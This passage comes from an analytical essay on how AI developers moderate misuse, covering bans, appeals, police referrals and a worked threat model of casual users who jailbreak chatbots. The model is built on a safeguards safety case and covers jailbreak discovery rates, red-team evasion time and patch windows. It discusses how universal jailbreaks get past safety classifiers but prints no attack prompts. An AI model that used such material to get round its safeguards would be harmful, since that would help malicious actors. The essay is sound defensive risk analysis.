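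For more serious decisions, trained staff at OpenAI read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag as low risk, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. At Google, a ban may extend beyond the chatbot. The company's terms, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allow it to suspend a person's entire Google Account for severe or repeated violations, which could cut them off from their email.

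OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when their teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the 200-plus referrals and no figures for earlier quarters. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Such material is illegal whatever a person's reason for having it, so OpenAI can report it without working out what they intended.

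Anthropic's practice is less clear. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that the company referred two conversations to the police within six weeks and had published no threshold for such referrals.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. For the first half of 2026, 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, gives 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, about 11% of appeals.

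The Chinese report treats the low success rate as a sign that appeals are nearly useless, but the rate could also be low because most of the bans were correct. The figures don't show how many casual users lost their accounts, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries and for other breaches of its terms. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in either period. Someone who makes spam accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal, and a person who was only joking may not bother, so the 42,000 reversals are a minimum for the number of wrongful bans.

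Losing an account can be a nuisance or a serious problem, depending on how much of a person's work is in it. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, though it may restrict this after some violations. It can also put a whole organisation on hold over unusual activity, which locks out members who did nothing wrong.

People who keep their accounts also lose privacy, because human reviewers may read a conversation before deciding that it was a joke or a story. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but people who know about the monitoring may still censor themselves. The Florida case raised the concern that some would hide violent thoughts they need help with, and that OpenAI would then get no warning.

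A police referral can get someone jailed before a court has decided whether they are guilty. Rijo describes a case in Brazil in which a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A user's messages alone are a poor basis for telling a threat from role-play.

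The opposite mistake can be fatal. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada. After staff reviewed it, the company banned the user but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible or imminent planning. In February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia (1News, 2026). OpenAI later found that the killer had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said that under its current rules the company would have referred the first account to the police.

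Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. But the ban did little to protect anyone, because it only removed one chatbot account and the user had another. When staff think a person might be dangerous, closing the account can make things worse if nobody is monitoring them afterward.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users, who no longer need to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. People planning violence may well leave those details out, but so do people who are joking or venting, and the looser criteria will probably catch more of both. OpenAI has promised its first report on community safety for early 2027. To show whether the change was worth it, the report would need to include how many referrals exposed a real danger and how many were mistakes, and OpenAI has not promised either figure.

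## How to enter casual users into a threat model: a worked example

Most threat models start with someone who wants to do harm, so a person who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun has no obvious place in them. One way to add casual users is to take a model of malicious actors and ask which of its numbers a large group of harmless people would change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) provides a suitable model. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its AI assistant adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk from one kind of misuse. The argument depends on how much extra time a person trying to do harm must spend because of the safeguards.

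### How the uplift model works

The model covers novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means that a novice works for more than two weeks towards large-scale harm, so the model excludes a student who asks one alarming question out of curiosity.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert estimates |
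| D | Damage per successful attempt | Expert estimates |
| T | Time a novice is willing to spend, which varies between people | Expert estimates |
| p(t) | Chance of success after time t, with or without the AI | Expert estimates and tests of the AI's abilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice would make per day if nothing blocked them | Expert estimates and tests of the AI's abilities |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red teaming |

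The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how T varies from one novice to another, so the integral is the average chance of success across all of them. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the chance of success with one, evidently by mistake.) Safeguards enter through a second equation:

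p_post(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r ÷ Q)

Without safeguards, r requests take r ÷ Q days. With safeguards, a novice needs E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten novices a year start a project that needs 100 answers. At five requests a day this takes 20 days, and evading the safeguards adds 60 more. Eight of the ten would spend 20 days on the project, but only two would spend 80. If everyone who gets all the answers has a 1% chance of success, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.08 a year to 0.02. If the same novices would achieve 0.005 successes a year without AI, the uplift that remains with safeguards is 0.015 successes a year, which is then multiplied by D.

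To measure E(r), experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and red teamers try to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each red teamer's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, and the developer combines and extends these curves.

The developer handles account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty for each one. A second team sets the size of this penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. If a new account takes three days to get and a tester would have lost four, E(r) rises by 12 days.

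Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from answers beyond a fixed number per day. They also assume that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. They admit that some of these assumptions are false but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The red teamers also have to be more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for.

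That last condition seems easy to meet. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) also models attackers who have only a chat window and limited resources. It cites earlier work that found the vast majority of attacks on machine learning systems use primitive methods. Although a hired professional should do better than one such attacker, a few dozen professionals may not outperform all of the product's users combined.

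Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem. After release, they write, many more people can look for jailbreaks, and people who intend no misuse may find universal ones and share them with the novices. Their red team keeps working after the launch and may search the web or buy jailbreaks on black markets, so a hobbyist's post would lower the measured E(r) once a tester found it. But the model doesn't forecast how often such posts will appear, and it includes no other effects of casual users.

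### Three channels for casual users

This extension is new and untested, and most of its numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. It adds casual users to the threat model through direct harm, public discovery and review load.

Direct harm is the damage that casual users do themselves. The formula is the one behind the argument from number, with attempts per person added:

direct harm = people × attempts each × success rate × harm per success

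*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk from malicious hackers in much the same way, into the number of actors, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk from AI across its nine scenarios. The paper also warns against using its exact figures for decisions, and that warning applies even more strongly to the invented figures here.

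If 100,000 people each try twice a month to make a sexual image of a real person, and 1% of the attempts succeed, they make 2,000 such images a month. If the same people try to make a chatbot swear, they may succeed far more often, but the harm per success is close to zero. The same is true when they ask about nerve agents, because casual users don't build weapons. They add to the risk from weapons only if they make it easier for somebody else to build one.

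One way they could do so is public discovery. The rate at which casual users post universal jailbreaks is

λ = people × attempts each × chance that an attempt yields a universal jailbreak that is posted

Only attempts on the subject in question count toward λ. Someone who spends every evening trying to get past a filter on erotica adds nothing to λ for biological weapons, unless the same trick also works there.

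Review load is the staff time that casual users take up. Suppose that 100,000 people each make five attempts a week, the system sends a tenth of these to human reviewers, and each review takes three minutes. That comes to 2,500 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 62 people. If the developer has only 30 reviewers, the queue grows and malicious actors keep their accounts for longer. E(r) then falls even without a new jailbreak.

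Automation can do much of this work. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage, which examined roughly 110 exchanges for each one it blocked, with no human involved. Working out what an account's owner is trying to do is harder to automate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help, at first only for suspected cyberattacks on some of its products.

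### How often a public jailbreak would be live

Suppose 100,000 persistent users each make five attempts a week on a heavily guarded subject, and each attempt has a 2 in 10 million chance of producing a universal jailbreak that the user then posts publicly. Then λ is 0.1 a week, or one public universal jailbreak every ten weeks on average.

Each one stays live until the developer closes it. If the patch time τ is two weeks, the average number live at any moment is λτ, or 0.2. If jailbreaks appear at random times, the chance that at least one is live is

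1 − exp(−λτ)

which is about 18% here.

| Case | λ per week | Average τ in weeks | Chance that a jailbreak is live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 2 | 18% |
| Twice as many people | 0.2 | 2 | 33% |
| Patch time halved | 0.1 | 1 | Just under 10% |
| Nine in ten fixes take one week, the tenth takes 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 25% |

Doubling the group doesn't quite double the chance that a jailbreak is live, because two are sometimes live at once. In the last row, the developer fixes most jailbreaks twice as fast as in the starting case, but a few slow repairs mean that one is live more often. Slow repairs do happen. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak, found by government testers, that led the company to fundamentally rework its safeguards instead of just patching the exploit.

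The 18% falls within Anthropic's May 2025 forecast of at most one day in every five to ten, but only because of the numbers chosen. Anthropic's later record is a better check. By February 2026, about 39 weeks after the forecast, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its weapons classifiers. At a rate of 0.1 a week, there should have been about four, and the chance of seeing none would have been only 2%. Unless Anthropic missed some, the true rate was probably below about 0.08 a week. At 0.08 a week and a two-week patch time, the 18% would fall to roughly 14%, and the real figure could be far lower.

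The least certain input is the chance per attempt. Paid testers found 13 of what Cunningham and colleagues call high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that get reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, in 695,000 attempts on an older system. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the production system. The production rate, roughly 5 in a million, is 25 times the chance assumed above. If casual users were as good as these testers and posted everything they found, λ would be 2.5 a week and a jailbreak would be live more than 99% of the time.

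Casual users are surely less skilled than the testers, and they don't post everything. But nobody has measured how large the difference is, and a single discovery is a weak basis for estimating even the testers' rate. An analyst could get almost any answer from "hardly ever" to "nearly always" by changing the assumed difference. Until somebody measures it, Anthropic's nine months without a known public jailbreak are better evidence than any calculation from the number of casual users.

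### What a live jailbreak does for a malicious actor

In the earlier example, a novice needed 20 days for the answers and 60 more to evade the safeguards. If a working jailbreak is on the web, copying it takes almost no time, so E(r) drops to nearly zero while the jailbreak works. If it kept working indefinitely, eight of the ten novices would finish instead of two, and the expected number of successes would return to 0.08 a year.

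A patch limits the damage. A novice who starts on the day the jailbreak appears gets 70 answers in the two weeks before the patch. If the safeguards then slow each answer as much as they did before, the other 30 take 24 days, and the whole project takes 38 days instead of 80. If the patch came after one week, the project would take 59 days. Whether the difference between 38 and 59 days matters depends on how many novices would give up between those two points, and the experts' estimates of T should show how many would.

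These figures somewhat overstate how well a real jailbreak would work. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gets the same answer to every question as unrestricted access would. Real jailbreaks often fail on some questions or make the answers worse. Copying a prompt also doesn't prevent an account ban, so that part of E(r) would remain.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and total failure of the safeguards, in which a universal jailbreak appears and nobody fixes it. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need time to make progress. They conclude that a developer who responds within one month would be quick enough. But they call their approach a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and say one month would be too slow if a person could cause large-scale harm within days of getting a jailbreak.

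### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for λ treats every attempt as independent, but in practice people copy one another. If nine in ten attempts repeat an earlier one, only 50,000 of the 500,000 weekly attempts are new. Then λ falls to 0.01, and the chance that a jailbreak is live falls to about 2%. Discoveries also cluster, for instance when a new model attracts attention. Because the formula gives a long-run average, it would understate the risk in the weeks after a launch.

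Skill doesn't stay constant either, and automation may soon matter more than the number of people. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission to its bounty on each of eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers had taken weeks to months. A hobbyist with a similar tool could do the work of many people, and λ would then depend on who has such tools and how much computing power they can afford. For now the developer probably has the advantage, because it can find and fix weaknesses before the public finds them.

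The number of attempts also depends on the safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic expected only limited interest in jailbreaking its weapons classifiers, because they blocked few uses. A year later, Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which gave students and researchers a reason to try to bypass the safeguards. A broader filter can lower the chance that each attempt succeeds but increase the number of attempts, so it could raise or lower λ.

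λ does not include jailbreaks that are shared privately. A jailbreak that circulates in a closed group reaches fewer people, but the developer may not hear of it for months. If such groups find only one jailbreak every 50 weeks and each jailbreak works for 20 weeks, the chance that at least one is live at a given time is 33%, higher than for public jailbreaks in the starting case. This matters only if a malicious actor belongs to the group. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that many flaws in ordinary software that have public attack code are never used in attacks, while many attacks use unpublished code. The number of public jailbreaks could likewise be a poor guide to how many malicious actors use jailbreaks.

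The most serious problem is that people can save the answers. The uplift model assumes that novices don't benefit from more than a fixed number of answers per day. If somebody could instead ask all 100 questions in one afternoon and work from the saved text, the relevant figure would be the chance that a jailbreak is live at some point while the person is planning, rather than on a given day. With the starting figures, the chance of that happening within six months is 94%. Halving the patch time would reduce it only to 93%.

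Anthropic expects, though not confidently, that someone with months to spend would gain far more from ongoing help than from a single session. If so, patching jailbreaks quickly helps a lot. Otherwise, patching does very little, and the developer has to keep jailbreaks from becoming public.

### A plan for each kind of harm

Loosening the limits is sensible for content that harms nobody else, such as swearing, insults and violent fiction. Direct harm is close to zero however many people succeed, so the main burden of these attempts is the time spent reviewing them. In the example with 62 reviewers, allowing such content would free about 50 of them for more serious cases if it accounted for four-fifths of the attempts. The developer should not expect λ for weapons to fall as well, since these users weren't asking about weapons.

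Harms that a single output can cause, such as a sexual image of a classmate, need a different approach. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests can do significant harm, and a patch can't undo an image that is already circulating. Friction, which makes the output more trouble to get through measures such as a delay, a check before the image appears, or a requirement to verify the account, can reduce the number of people who try and how often they try. Suppose friction makes nine in ten of the 100,000 image makers give up, and the remaining 10,000 are more determined and succeed three times as often. The number of images still falls from 2,000 a month to 600.

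Legal remedies have to deal with those 600 and with people who switch to unfiltered models. Fast removal and penalties for making or sharing the images apply whichever tool someone used. They also reduce the harm per success if they stop an image from spreading.

For severe harms that take a long project, the developer can try to lower any of the factors in λτ. In the basic formula, halving any one of them has the same effect, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to lower. The size of the group is probably the hardest to change. Layered safeguards lower the chance that an attempt works, and they still help if malicious actors can save the answers they get.

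Bounties lower the share of discoveries that people post. If rewards persuaded half of finders to report privately, λ would halve. But casual users need an easy way to report, because few of them will apply to a formal programme. One aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to provide a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for submitting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

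Fast patching lowers τ, but a hurried fix may block more harmless requests, as the new Fable 5 classifier did, so it is reasonable to reserve the fastest response for the worst findings. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A temporary block that annoys some users for a few days can end the live period while engineers work on a better fix.

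Each of these choices depends on something that a developer or researcher could measure.

| Choice | What to measure | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen limits on harmless content | Attempts on subjects that are still forbidden, before and after | A lasting rise, which would suggest that users moved on to worse targets |
| Rely on friction for single-output harms | How many of the people who stop have switched to unfiltered tools | Most of them have, so removal and legal penalties deserve more of the effort |
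| Ban repeat offenders | Share of the harm that comes from repeat users | A small share, which would favour changing the product for everyone |
| Spend on fast patching | Whether novices can finish a harmless test project from answers saved in one session | They can, so the money should go into preventing jailbreaks |
| Pay bounties to outsiders | Share of jailbreaks that automated testing finds first | Nearly all, so the developer needs fewer outside testers |
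| Include casual users in the model of severe harm | Share of closed malicious accounts that had used a public jailbreak | Almost none over several years, so analysts could leave this channel out |
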